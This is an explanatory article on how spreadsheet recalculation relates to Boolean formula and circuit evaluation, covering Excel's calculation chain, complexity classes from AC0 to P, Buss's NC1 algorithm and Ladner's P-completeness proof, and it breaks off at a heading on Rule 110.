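# Spreadsheet recalculation as formula evaluation and as circuit evaluation

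## What happens when a workbook is recalculated, and what counts as checking it?

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each addressed by a column letter and a row number, so B3 is the cell in the second column and third row. A workbook is a file containing one or more of these grids, called sheets. Its input cells hold values that somebody typed in, and its computed cells hold spreadsheet formulas, such as =A1+B1, from which the program works out a value. Since a spreadsheet formula can refer to cells that hold other spreadsheet formulas, a workbook is a network of small calculations, and a change to one input may alter thousands of results. Recalculation means updating those results. Two workbooks with the same number of cells can differ a good deal in how far recalculation can be split among processors, how much memory it takes and how easily somebody else can check it.

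A workbook with five cells is enough to show the parts.

| Cell | Content | Value | References to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| B1 | =A1*1.2 | 120 | 2 |
| C1 | =B1+5 | 125 | 1 |
| C2 | =B1-5 | 115 | 1 |
| D1 | =C1*C2 | 14,375 | 0 |

The dependency graph has an arrow from each cell to every cell whose formula refers to it. Here its five arrows run from A1 to B1, from B1 to C1 and C2, and from C1 and C2 to D1. The depth of a workbook (some papers call it span or path depth) is the number of computed cells on the longest path through this graph. The path A1, B1, C1, D1 contains three computed cells, and no path contains more, so the depth is 3.

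The fan-out of a cell is the number of references to it. A computed cell is reused if its fan-out is greater than one, and B1 is the only such cell here. If ten cells referred to A1, its fan-out would be ten, but that would not count as reuse because A1 does not have to be computed.

### How Excel recalculates

Excel recalculates a workbook in three stages, which Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes for the 2013 version. It first builds a "dependency tree", a record of which cells depend on which. From this it builds a calculation chain, a list of all the computed cells in the order in which to evaluate them. Then it evaluates them. The word "tree" is loose because, as Francoeur (2002) points out in *Algorithms using Java for Spreadsheet Dependent Cell Recomputation*, a cell with two dependents, such as B1 here, rules out a tree in the strict sense. He instead uses a directed acyclic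 graph, a network of arrows with no loops, though he draws his arrows the other way, from a cell to the cells it refers to.

Excel works out the right order as it calculates. If the chain begins with D1, Excel starts on D1, finds that it depends on a cell without an up-to-date value, and moves D1 down the chain. The order settles after a few recalculations, which is why a newly opened worksheet often recalculates faster after the first few. According to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*, Excel also saves the chain in the file so that it doesn't have to start from scratch the next time the file is loaded. A workbook may have several valid chains. The small workbook has two: (B1, C1, C2, D1) and (B1, C2, C1, D1).

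Now somebody types 200 into A1. Excel marks every direct and indirect dependent of A1 (B1, C1, C2 and D1) as out of date, which Microsoft calls "dirty". It then goes down the chain and evaluates the dirty cells, which gives 240, 245, 235 and 57,575. A change further along the chain leaves fewer cells to recalculate. If A1 is still 100 and somebody edits C1 to =B1+6, Excel rebuilds the tree and the chain because the structure may have changed, but only C1 and D1 need new values (126 and 14,490).

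Francoeur's Java library, ExcelComp, recalculates a workbook without Excel. To find the dirty cells, it starts with the changed cell and collects, in rounds, the cells that refer directly to any cell found in the previous round. If A1 changes, the rounds find B1, then C1 and C2, then D1, then nothing. The search reaches D1 through both C1 and C2, so a further step removes duplicates. To evaluate a cell, the library first evaluates the cells it refers to, and so on back to cells that the change did not affect, whose current values are still correct.

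When a user saves the workbook, the file keeps the result of each computed cell, called the stored value, beside its spreadsheet formula. In manual mode, Excel does not recalculate dirty cells until the user asks, so a file saved before then can hold stale values even if nobody made a mistake in arithmetic. Some functions, such as NOW and RANDBETWEEN, can change their value although no argument has changed. Microsoft calls these functions volatile, and Excel re-evaluates them and all their dependents at every recalculation. It is therefore not an error when a stored value that depends on NOW differs from one computed a day later.

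A circular reference occurs when a cell depends on itself, directly or through other cells. Excel warns the user about circular references, but it can also iterate on request. A workbook that contains one has no valid order of evaluation and no depth, and both Francoeur's model and the theory of circuits exclude it.

### Time, parallel steps and memory

Recalculation is easy on one processor. For each computed cell, the program keeps a count of the references that still lack a value. D1's count starts at two. Whenever a value is ready, the program lowers the count of each cell that refers to it and evaluates any cell whose count reaches zero. It evaluates each computed cell once and follows each reference once, so the time is roughly proportional to the number of cells plus the number of references. The small workbook has five of each. A range such as A1:A1000 counts as a thousand references.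 The estimate assumes that one addition or multiplication takes a fixed time, which is reasonable for numbers of fixed length.

It also assumes that the program stores each result. Otherwise, the program would calculate B1 once for each cell that refers to it, which is twice here. If two more cells used D1 and another cell combined their results, the program would calculate B1 four times. Repeating that pattern would raise the count to eight.

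A computer can therefore recalculate a large workbook. The open questions concern two other resources. One is the number of parallel steps, or how many rounds the work takes when any number of processors can share it. The small workbook takes three rounds: B1, then C1 and C2 together, then D1. Excel has been able to evaluate independent parts of the chain at the same time since its 2007 version.

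Recalculating a workbook never needs more rounds than the workbook's depth, and may need fewer. For example, a running total over 1,024 payments, in which each row adds its payment to the total of the row above, has a depth of about 1,024. But the last total is just the sum of the payments, so processors can compute it in ten rounds by adding the payments in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. The depth of the best machine for evaluating a workbook can therefore differ from the depth of the workbook, and complexity theory classifies the machine.

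The other resource is memory. An evaluator that stores every intermediate result needs memory proportional to the number of cells. An evaluator at the opposite extreme has room for only a few cell addresses, each about 20 bits long if the workbook has a million cells, so it can refer to cells but cannot store a column of results.

### Spreadsheet formulas and Boolean formulas

The theory deals mostly with networks whose values are 0 and 1. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) defines a Boolean circuit as a directed acyclic graph of gates, where each gate applies a logical function such as AND to its inputs. A Boolean formula is a circuit whose graph is a tree, so each intermediate result is used exactly once. *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990) similarly describes the evaluation of Boolean formulas as the analogue of circuit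 evaluation in which every gate has a fan-out of 1.

The word "formula" therefore has two meanings here. The spreadsheet formula =AND(A1,B1) corresponds to a single gate, whereas a Boolean formula corresponds to a whole workbook that reuses no computed cell. Input cells can be reused because the same variable may appear at any number of the tree's leaves. The five-cell workbook is not a tree because it reuses B1, but it becomes one if B1's calculation is written out twice, as in =(A1\*1.2+5)\*(A1\*1.2-5). Copying every reused part in this way is called unfolding.

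### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that a given kind of machine can solve within given limits. A problem here is a yes-or-no question about inputs of any length n, such as a whole workbook written out as text. Questions about numbers can be put in this form by asking about one symbol at a time, such as whether the third digit of D1 is a 3, and Buss and colleagues adopt that convention. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each n. There must also be a simple procedure that describes the nth circuit, because otherwise a family could answer questions that no computer can.

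The smallest circuit class that matters here is AC0. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) gives the standard definition of AC0 as circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the number of layers is the same for ten cells as for ten million. TC0 circuits also have majority gates, which output TRUE when more than half their inputs are TRUE and make counting possible. A TC0 circuit can therefore determine whether more than half the cells in a column are TRUE, which an AC0 circuit can't do.

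NC1 circuits again use gates with at most two inputs, so an output that depends on all n inputs needs at least log₂ n layers, or about 20 for a million inputs. NC1 allows any constant multiple of log₂ n layers and still requires polynomial size. Multiplying two n-bit integers, adding n of them, and sorting n of them are all in NC1. NC allows the depth to grow as any fixed power of log n, and theorists use it to model the problems that parallel machines can solve quickly.

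L is the class of problems that an ordinary one-processor machine can solve with working memory of at most a constant times log n. Working memory excludes the input, which the machine can read but not overwrite. P is the class of problems that a one-processor machine can solve in time polynomial in n.

These classes form the chain AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NC ⊆ P. Two-input gates can compute a majority vote in logarithmic depth, so TC0 is contained in NC1. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth by storing, for each layer, which input it is evaluating and the value of the other input if it has already computed it, so NC1 is contained in L. Borodin proved that depth (log n)² is enough for every problem in L, which places L in NC. NC is contained in P because one processor can evaluate the gates of a polynomial-size circuit one at a time in polynomial time.

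Theorists use reductions to compare problems within a class. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, a Boolean circuit can be translated into a workbook by writing each AND gate as a product of two cells and each NOT gate as 1 minus a cell. The translation must use limited computing power, because otherwise it could solve A directly and output a trivial instance of B. Buss and colleagues allow only translations that can be computed in AC0.

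A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1, and evaluating Boolean circuits is complete for P. If any NC1-complete problem had a TC0 method, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. Similarly, a P-complete problem has no fast parallel algorithm unless every problem in P has one.

### Which separations are proved

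The only proved gap between neighbours in the chain is between AC0 and TC0, because constant-depth AND and OR gates cannot take a majority vote. From TC0 upwards, every ⊆ could still be an equality. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but as of November 2026 nobody appears to have published a proof that separates TC0 from NC1, or either NC1 or L from P. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) treats the gap between constant and logarithmic depth as a fundamental open problem. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues from the unwelcome consequence that TC0 would otherwise contain all of NL, the version of L that may also guess. Its argument centres on whether a path of arrows leads from one node of a graph to another, which in a workbook is the question of whether one cell depends on another.

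Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, singles out L = BPL among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. It means that random choices don't increase the range of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. A paper that OpenAI published in November may also contain a proof that a Boolean circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to test a list of n items for duplicates. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that specialists have not yet confirmed this step, which the company's model used in proving a theorem about multiplying matrices. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) adds that all earlier lower bounds for general circuits on such problems grew only in proportion to n. If the proof holds, it is a real advance, but still far from separating NC1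 from P, since the usual route is to find a problem in P whose Boolean formulas grow faster than every polynomial.

Anthropic's Claude proved a much larger bound for circuits that only add and multiply. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that no such circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. A workbook made of sums and products therefore needs more than polynomially many cells to compute the permanent. This limits what a small workbook can compute, but not how fast one can evaluate an existing workbook.

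The largest recent advance on memory came in 2025, when Ryan Williams proved that a computation of t steps needs memory of only about the square root of t, where specialists had thought it needed nearly t, as Spektrum's *Informatik* recounts. His proof builds on a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz for evaluating trees in little memory. For a million steps, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is 20, so the result is still far from showing that L equals P. A proof that they differ is no closer. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) notes that nobody has shown, without unproved assumptions, that L differs even from a version of L with a large borrowed memory that the machine must return unchanged.

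General belief is weaker support than it may sound. Hundreds of studies relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems require a search through nearly every possible answer. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. Williams, who is helping to organise an independent review of the announcements, recalls in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he had long doubted the hypothesis. If it is false, that would be no evidence that NC equals P, but the episode is a good reason to keep writing "unless NC equals P".

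### Three checking tasks

In the sense the theory covers, checking a workbook means checking that its values follow from its inputs and spreadsheet formulas. If B1 contains 1.2 but should contain 1.19, every value can pass this check even though the workbook is wrong. Even in this narrow sense, people use "checking" for three different tasks.

A checker that computes every value does what Excel does. The checker receives 100 and the four spreadsheet formulas and has to produce 120, 125, 115 and 14,375. Comparing these results with anyone else's figures is then trivial.

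To confirm only the final value, the checker receives the input, the spreadsheet formulas and the claim that D1 is 14,375, while B1, C1 and C2 are blank. This happens when a figure in a report comes with a workbook whose stored values are missing or stale. The checker can use a different calculation from the workbook's, such as noting that D1 is 25 less than the square of B1, and 14,400 minus 25 is 14,375. When all values are 0 or 1, confirming that the last cell is 1 is exactly the evaluation problem for Boolean circuits if the workbook reuses computed cells, or for Boolean formulas if it doesn't, so the completeness theorems apply directly.

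A checker confirming a full set of stored values has much more information to use. With 120, 125, 115 and 14,375 all in the file, it can make a local check at each computed cell, which tests whether the stored value equals the cell's formula applied to the stored values it refers to. For example, it checks that 120 equals 100 times 1.2 and that 125 equals 120 plus 5. The checks can be done in any order or at the same time. If all four pass, all four values are right. B1 is right because it refers only to an input, C1 and C2 are right because B1 is, and D1 is right because C1 and C2 are. The same argument works along the calculation chain of any workbook without circular references. It fails when there are circular references. For example, if F1 contains =F2 and F2 contains =F1, both cells pass whenever their stored values are equal, whatever the number is.

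A cell can pass its local check and still hold a wrong value. Suppose B1 wrongly holds 130, and C1, C2 and D1 follow from it as 135, 125 and 16,875. All four values are wrong, but only the local check at B1 fails.

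## How hard is evaluation when each computed result is used only once?

A workbook that contains only 0s and 1s and reuses no computed cell is a Boolean formula. Computing its last cell is an instance of the Boolean formula value problem, which is to decide whether a formula built from AND, OR and NOT is true, given a value for each variable. Substituting the values is easy, so Buss and colleagues start from formulas that already contain 0s and 1s, such as (1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0).

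One processor can quickly evaluate a formula in which each computed result is used only once, as it can any workbook. Evaluating the formula with few layers of gates is harder. A formula of n symbols needs at least log₂ n layers, but the obvious method, working from the innermost brackets outwards, needs as many layers as the formula is deep, and a formula of a million symbols can be half a million operations deep. Work published between 1971 and 1987 showed that a constant multiple of log n layers is enough for every formula, however deep.

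### Cutting a chain in the middle

The method is easiest to see in a chain. Suppose B1 holds 0 and each of the next eight cells combines the cell before it with one typed-in value from column A.

| Cell | Spreadsheet formula | Value in column A | Result if the previous cell is 0 | Result if the previous cell is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | =AND(B1,A2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B3 | =OR(B2,A3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
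| B4 | =AND(B3,A4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B5 | =OR(B4,A5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B6 | =AND(B5,A6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B7 | =OR(B6,A7) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B8 | =AND(B7,A8) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B9 | =OR(B8,A9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Going down the column takes eight rounds and gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If we cut the chain after B5, we can evaluate both halves at the same time, because the first half affects B6 to B9 only through B5, which is a single bit. One processor evaluates B6 to B9 assuming B5 is 0 and gets 0 for B9. Another assumes B5 is 1 and gets 1 for B9. At the same time, a third computes B5 and gets 1. All three finish after four rounds, and a fifth round selects the correct value for B9, which is 1.

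Each half can be split again in the same way, down to single cells. In the last two columns of the table, each cell is a function of one missing bit, with two entries. Processors can then join neighbouring functions. The first round joins B2 with B3, B4 with B5, B6 with B7 and B8 with B9. For example, the joined function for B4 and B5 gives 1 whatever B3 is. The second round joins the four results into two functions, one from B1 to B5 and the other from B5 to B9. The third joins these two, and looking up B1 = 0 in the result gives B9 = 1. Eight cells therefore take three rounds of joining, plus one step to fill in the table and another to look up the answer. A chain of 1,024 cells takes ten rounds, and a chain of a million takes 20.

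### From chains to trees

In a tree, both operands of an operation may be large, but some cut always comes close to dividing the tree in half, even if none does so exactly. Such a cut can be found by starting at the root and moving to the larger operand until the subtree there has at most two thirds of the symbols. That subtree still has at least about a third of them, because the larger operand is never much less than half of the expression that contains it.

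Let G be this part, F₀ the rest of the formula with 0 in place of G, and F₁ the rest with 1 in its place. The whole formula then equals (G AND F₁) OR ((NOT G) AND F₀). G, F₀ and F₁ are each at most about two thirds as long as the original, and processors can cut them in the same way and evaluate them at the same time. A million symbols shrink to one after about 34 successive cuts. Each cut adds three layers of gates, so about 100 layers are enough, whether the original was 20 operations deep or 400,000.

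Spira showed in 1971 that every Boolean formula of size n has an equivalent formula with depth proportional to log n and size at most proportional to n². In 1974 Richard Brent showed how to convert arithmetic formulas into circuits with logarithmic depth and only linear size. Researchers call this restructuring "balancing".

### The cost of finding the cuts

Spira's theorem guarantees that each formula has a shallow version. A circuit for the formula value problem receives the formula as input, so it must also find that version. To find one cut, it must count the symbols in the operands, which takes about log n layers. The next cut depends on where the previous one fell, so a direct implementation needs log n layers for each of log n cuts. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with a million symbols then needs 400 layers instead of 20.

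In 1977 Nancy Lynch proved that a machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate Boolean formulas. At each operation, the machine can evaluate the longer operand first, keep its value, which is one bit, and then evaluate the shorter operand. It has to keep that bit only while it evaluates the shorter operand, which is at most half as long as the part of the formula that contains it. In a formula of a million symbols, the machine therefore never keeps more than 20 of these bits at once. It needs about 20 more bits for its place in the text, and a few counters of similar size for matching brackets and comparing lengths.

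By Borodin's theorem, Lynch's result again gave a depth of (log n)². *A Unified Method for Placing Problems in Polylogarithmic Depth* (Krebs, Limaye and Ludwig, 2017) recounts that Stephen Cook then conjectured that her memory bound was the best possible. The conjecture is now known to be false unless L equals NC1. Cook and Arvind Gupta weakened the case for it in 1985 by reducing the depth to log n times log log n, a bound that Vijaya Ramachandran reached independently in 1986. For a million symbols, that is about 86 layers, again ignoring constants. *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (Buss, 1987) removed the log log n factor. Buss, Cook, Gupta and Ramachandran published a simpler account in 1992.

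### Buss's game

The proof describes evaluation as a game between two players, the Pebbler and the Challenger. The Pebbler begins by claiming that the formula is true. In the basic version, the Pebbler then picks a part of the formula at each turn and claims a value for it. The Challenger responds by disputing either this new claim or the one already under dispute. The game ends when the Pebbler has claimed a value for every operand of the disputed operation. The Pebbler wins if the disputed value follows from the claimed operand values.

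If the formula is true, the Pebbler wins by making only true claims. If it is false, the opening claim is wrong, and the Challenger wins by always disputing a wrong claim with no wrong claim beneath it. The last operation then has correct operands but an incorrect claimed result, so checking that operation alone reveals the error.

In the chain above, suppose A5 is 0 instead of 1, so that B9 is 0. The Pebbler wrongly claims that B9 is 1, and then has to claim a value for B5. If the Pebbler claims 1, the Challenger disputes B5. If the Pebbler claims 0, which is correct, the Challenger keeps disputing B9. Either way, only four cells are left in dispute. Two more turns reduce them to a single cell, where the error is plain.

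A game of this kind can be turned into a circuit. Each choice by the Pebbler becomes an OR, since one good choice is enough, and each choice by the Challenger becomes an AND, since the Pebbler must be able to answer all of them. The circuit's depth is proportional to the number of bits needed to record one play. The problems that such games decide with a constant multiple of log n bits form the class ALOGTIME ("alternating logarithmic time"), which is the same as NC1.

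Picking out one of n positions takes log n bits, so a record of about log n turns again has (log n)² bits. Buss avoided this by restricting the Pebbler to a few positions that both players can work out from the earlier moves, so that a constant number of bits describes each turn.

The circuit first rewrites the formula in postfix notation, where each operator follows its operands, and puts the longer operand first. The chain becomes 0 1 AND 0 OR 0 AND 1 OR 1 AND 0 OR 1 AND 0 OR, which has 17 symbols. The circuit can find every symbol's new position by counting and adding, so this step takes only logarithmic depth.

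The players then keep track of a window of the text. In each round, the Pebbler may claim values at up to four positions, one for each quarter of the window. Each position is the end of the largest complete subformula that contains the quarter's first symbol and ends inside that quarter. The Challenger disputes one of these claims, and the window shrinks to its left, middle or right half. Because the longer operand comes first, any unclaimed symbol that still matters lies inside the window. Buss and colleagues record each round in ten bits: two for each of the four positions and two for the challenge. A formula of n symbols takes at most log₂ n + 1 rounds, so one with about a million symbols needs at most 210 bits.

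Buss (1993), in *Algorithms for Boolean formula evaluation and for tree-contraction*, later found a simpler method that doesn't need the longer-operand-first order. Balancing also takes fewer computational resources than it used to. Ganardi and Lohrey (2025), in *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers*, use an earlier result that a TC0 circuit can balance a tree, so finding the cuts is now the easier part of the work.

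### Why a still faster method is unlikely

To show that formula evaluation is complete for NC1, Buss also had to reduce every other problem in NC1 to it. For inputs of n bits, any such problem has a circuit of depth at most c log₂ n, for some constant c. Each gate has at most two inputs, so unfolding the circuit gives a tree with at most about 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c leaves, which is polynomial in n. Substituting the bits of an input into the leaves produces a Boolean formula whose value is the problem's answer for that input, so a method for evaluating formulas can solve every problem in NC1.

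The translation has to be very easy to compute. Buss and colleagues make the formula perfectly balanced, so that both operands of every operation have the same height. A balanced formula of height s has 2^(s+2) − 3 symbols, counting brackets, so a formula of height 1 has 5 and one of height 2 has 13. Simple arithmetic then determines the symbol at any position, without writing out the rest of the formula. In *The Boolean Formula Value Problem as Formal Language*, Lange calls this half of the theorem quite easy and the proof of membership in NC1 quite involved.

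Formula evaluation is therefore unlikely to have a TC0 method. The translation produces only perfectly balanced formulas, so these are already as hard to evaluate as any other formula, however deep its tree.

However, the difficulty depends greatly on how the formula is written. Buss showed that a machine can evaluate balanced formulas of ANDs and ORs in one left-to-right pass, with memory proportional to log log n, where n is the number of symbols. For a million symbols, log log n is between 4 and 5.

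### Trees of numbers

Most workbooks calculate with numbers, and the same cuts work there if the effect of one missing number on the result can be described briefly. Suppose D1 holds a cost of 100, and D2 to D5 contain =D1\*1.2, =D2+5, =D3\*2 and =D4-4. If we cut this chain after D3, the first half gives D3 = 1.2 × D1 + 5, and the second half gives D5 = 2 × D3 − 4. Together they give D5 = 2.4 × D1 + 6, which is 246.

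In general, if the first half turns X into B′X + C′ and the second turns Y into B″Y + C″, the whole turns X into BX + C, where B = B″B′ and C = B″C′ + C″. Two numbers are enough to describe a piece of any length, and joining two pieces takes two layers of arithmetic.

This works because the missing value enters a tree at only one place, so nothing can multiply it by itself. But in the five-cell workbook, D1 is B1² − 25 because B1 reaches it along two paths.

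The form of the description depends on the available operations. A semi-ring has addition and multiplication, a ring also has subtraction, and a field also has division by anything except zero.

| Operations in the tree | Effect of the missing value X | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | BX + C | 2 |
| The same, when the order of factors matters, as it does for matrices | BXC + D | 3 |
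| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | (BX + C)/(DX + E) | 4 |

In a ring, a simpler way to find B and C is to try both 0 and 1 for X, much like trying both values of a missing bit. Setting X to 0 gives C, and setting it to 1 gives B + C. In the example these are 6 and 8.4, so B is 2.4. Semi-rings include less obvious cases, such as trees of MIN and addition, because adding a number to the smaller of two values is the same as adding it to both and then taking the smaller.

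Cutting a formula into pieces is harder with numbers than with bits. A missing bit can be replaced by 0 and by 1, which leaves a complete formula in each case, but a missing number leaves a gap. With arbitrary cuts, a piece could have about log n gaps, and its description would no longer be short. Brent chose each new cut so that no piece had more than one gap. Buss and colleagues do the same in their game by adding five positions to the original four. With this change, a constant multiple of log n layers of arithmetic is enough for semi-rings, rings and fields.

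That result counts each addition or multiplication as one step, although exact results can become very long. Ganardi and Lohrey explain that logarithmic working memory is still enough to evaluate arithmetic expressions exactly. One proof first balances the expression so that its depth d is logarithmic. It then uses a theorem of Ben-Or and Cleve to turn the expression into a product of 4^d matrices of size 3 × 3, which is a polynomial number of matrices, and evaluates the product. Excel's numbers have a fixed length, so they don't grow in this way, but Excel rounds them, so a regrouped calculation may differ from the original in its last digits.

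Depth can also be a misleading guide to memory. Ershov proved that the number of registers, or storage places, needed to evaluate an arithmetic expression is its Strahler number. An input has Strahler number 0. If an operation's two operands have the same number, the operation's number is one higher. Otherwise, it is the larger of the two. A chain of any length has Strahler number 1, so a person evaluating it with a calculator needs to keep only one running figure. A balanced tree with 1,024 inputs has Strahler number 10.

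The cutting method becomes weaker when cells can apply arbitrary functions, such as looking up a result in a table. If each cell can take k values, the result can depend on a missing value in up to k^k ways, which is 4 for bits and 10 billion for ten possible values. For any fixed k, evaluation is still in NC1. If k can grow with the workbook, descriptions of this dependence may become too long to be useful. In that case, the method of Cook and Mertz needs about log n times log log n memory for a complete balanced tree. It does not extend directly to unbalanced trees, because balancing them first could raise the number of possible values from k to k^k.

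### One cell or many cells

The NC1 theorem is about formulas written as text, such as the single spreadsheet formula =OR(AND(OR(A1,A2),A3),A4). The brackets show which operands belong to which operation. A circuit can count the brackets to determine how deeply a symbol is nested and whether one part of the formula contains another.

When a tree is spread over many cells, each spreadsheet formula gives only the addresses of its operands, which theorists call a pointer representation. Buss points out in *Alogtime Algorithms for Tree Isomorphism, Comparison, and Canonization* that methods of logarithmic depth cannot parse a tree in this form unless NC1 equals L. They appear unable even to decide whether one node lies below another.

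Jenner, Köbler and colleagues (2002) state in *Completeness results for Graph Isomorphism* that the Boolean formula value problem is complete for NC1 when the formula is given as a string and for L when it is given as a tree of pointers. They credit the pointer result to a 1995 paper by Beaudry and McKenzie.

Following the addresses is enough to make the problem hard, even if the cells calculate nothing. Jenner and colleagues use another L-complete problem, which is to decide whether node v comes before node w in a single line whose arrows are listed in arbitrary order. In a workbook version of this problem, each node has a cell that copies the next node's cell, so D4 might contain =A9 and A9 might contain =F2. The exceptions are w's cell, which contains 1, and the cell at the end of the line, which contains 0. If v comes before w, the copies lead from v's cell to the 1, so v's cell has the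 value 1. Otherwise, they lead to the 0. The workbook reuses no cell and contains no AND or OR, yet finding the value of v's cell is as hard as any problem in L.

When each computed result is used only once, logarithmic memory is enough for evaluation. A machine with that much memory can follow the addresses, write the tree out as text and evaluate the text. It doesn't have to store the whole text because it can recompute each symbol when needed. Converting the tree from pointers to text is complete for the version of L that produces an output instead of a yes or no, so most of the difficulty lies in the conversion.

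The slogan "trees are NC1" is therefore right for a nested formula in one cell, but for a tree of cells the class is L, unless the two classes turn out to be equal. How much this matters depends on the machine. Repeated doubling can resolve a chain of a million copying cells. In each round, every cell looks up the cell it refers to and takes over that cell's reference, so after 20 rounds every cell points to the end of its chain. In a circuit of two-input gates, each round takes about 20 layers, because it has to select one of a million cells, and the total is about 400 layers. An ordinary processor avoids this extra factor of 20 because it can fetch the contents of an address in one step. Miller and Reif's 1985 tree contraction method evaluates arithmetic trees in logarithmic time on an idealised parallel computer with that ability.

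The layout of the workbook also affects how hard evaluation is. In the chain from B2 to B9, each cell refers to the one directly above it, so the row numbers give the order and there is no need to follow the addresses one by one. For a workbook with such a regular pattern, evaluation is again in NC1. A saved calculation chain doesn't help in the same way, because it only has to list each cell after the cells it refers to, and adjacent cells in the list may be unrelated. If the chain instead listed each cell's operands immediately before it, as postfix notation does, it would amount to postfix text, which Buss's 1987 theorem also covers.

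The difficulty of computing a tree's Strahler number also depends on how the tree is written. Ganardi and Lohrey proved that deciding whether the number is at least a given value is complete for NC1 if the tree is written as text and complete for L if it is given by pointers. If the input is a graph that stores repeated parts of the tree only once, the problem is complete for P.

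## Why does reusing computed results make evaluation P-complete?

The circuit value problem is to decide whether a chosen gate in a Boolean circuit has the value 1, given a 0 or 1 for each input. It differs from the formula value problem only in that several gates may use the same result. Formula evaluation is complete for NC1, or for L if the tree is spread over cells, while Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that circuit evaluation is complete for P.

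Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, show that circuit evaluation remains P-complete even if no result is used more than twice. If ten gates use another gate's value, that gate can pass it to two gates that copy it, each of which can pass it to two more, and so on. The problem also remains P-complete if the gates are listed in an order in which a program can evaluate them, so saving a spreadsheet's calculation chain doesn't make the problem easier in this sense.

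### One gate per cell

A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If A1 and B1 each hold 0 or 1, the spreadsheet formula =1-A1\*B1 is a NAND gate, because the product is 1 only when both cells are 1. NAND gates are enough to build every other logical function. For example, =1-A1\*A1 computes NOT A1. The four cells below compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of A1 and B1 is 1.

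| Cell | Spreadsheet formula | A1=0, B1=0 | A1=0, B1=1 | A1=1, B1=0 | A1=1, B1=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | =1-A1\*B1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D1 | =1-A1\*C1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E1 | =1-B1\*C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | =1-D1\*E1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both D1 and E1 refer to C1, so this small workbook already reuses a computed cell.

Any circuit can become a workbook in the same way, with an input cell for each input, a computed cell for each gate and a reference for each wire. A circuit with 50 inputs and 1,000 NAND gates becomes a workbook of 1,050 cells with the same depth. AND, OR and NOT gates also take one cell each. For example, the formula for an OR gate is =A1+B1-A1\*B1. A fast parallel method for recalculating any workbook would therefore also solve the circuit value problem.

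### Laying out a computation as a grid

Ladner also had to show that every problem in P reduces to evaluating a circuit. Intuitively, as Greenlaw and colleagues explain, computers consist of logic gates, and a polynomial-time computation can activate only polynomially many of them. The proof replaces the computer with a Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols and a head that is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step the head reads one symbol, may replace it, may change state, and moves at most one position. A Turing machine is slower than a real computer, but it can run any polynomial-time program in polynomial time.

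A simple machine can test whether a tape contains an even or odd number of 1s. It starts at the left in state E (even), switches between E and O (odd) whenever it reads a 1, and moves right until it reaches a blank, where it stays. If the tape holds 1, 0, 1, the whole computation fits in a small grid.

| Time | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head in E | 0 | 1 | blank |
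| 1 | 1 | 0, head in O | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, head in O | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank, head in E |

Since the head moves at most one position, each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours. At time 1, position 2 holds a 0 because it held a 0 before. It also has the head in state O, because the head was one position to the left, in state E, reading a 1. If none of the three entries above contains the head, the symbol stays the same. Umans illustrates this rule with similar three-cell examples in *A P-Complete Problem*.

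Each entry takes a fixed number of bits: one for each possible symbol, one for each state, and one to record that the head is elsewhere. This machine has three symbols and two states, so an entry takes six bits, and a small circuit computes them from the 18 bits of the three entries above. The same circuit works at every position and time. A machine that runs for t steps can reach at most t + 1 positions, so about t² copies of the circuit are enough, or a million for 1,000 steps. The input goes into the top row, and the answer comes out at an agreed position in the bottom row. If t is polynomial in the length of the input, so is the number of copies.

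The grid repeats one block in a regular pattern, so the translation can use simple arithmetic to find each gate's number and connections, without running the machine. A spreadsheet user does much the same by writing the formulas for one position and filling them down and across.

The grid is small only because it reuses results. Each entry away from the edges contributes to three entries in the next row. A tree would need a separate copy for each use, so the number of copies would triple with every row. An entry 20 rows down would need about 3.5 billion copies of entries from the top row.

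Greenlaw and colleagues add that the circuit can be the same for every problem, apart from its size. The machine can be a universal one, which reads its program from its tape, so only the top row changes from one problem to the next.

### Rule 110

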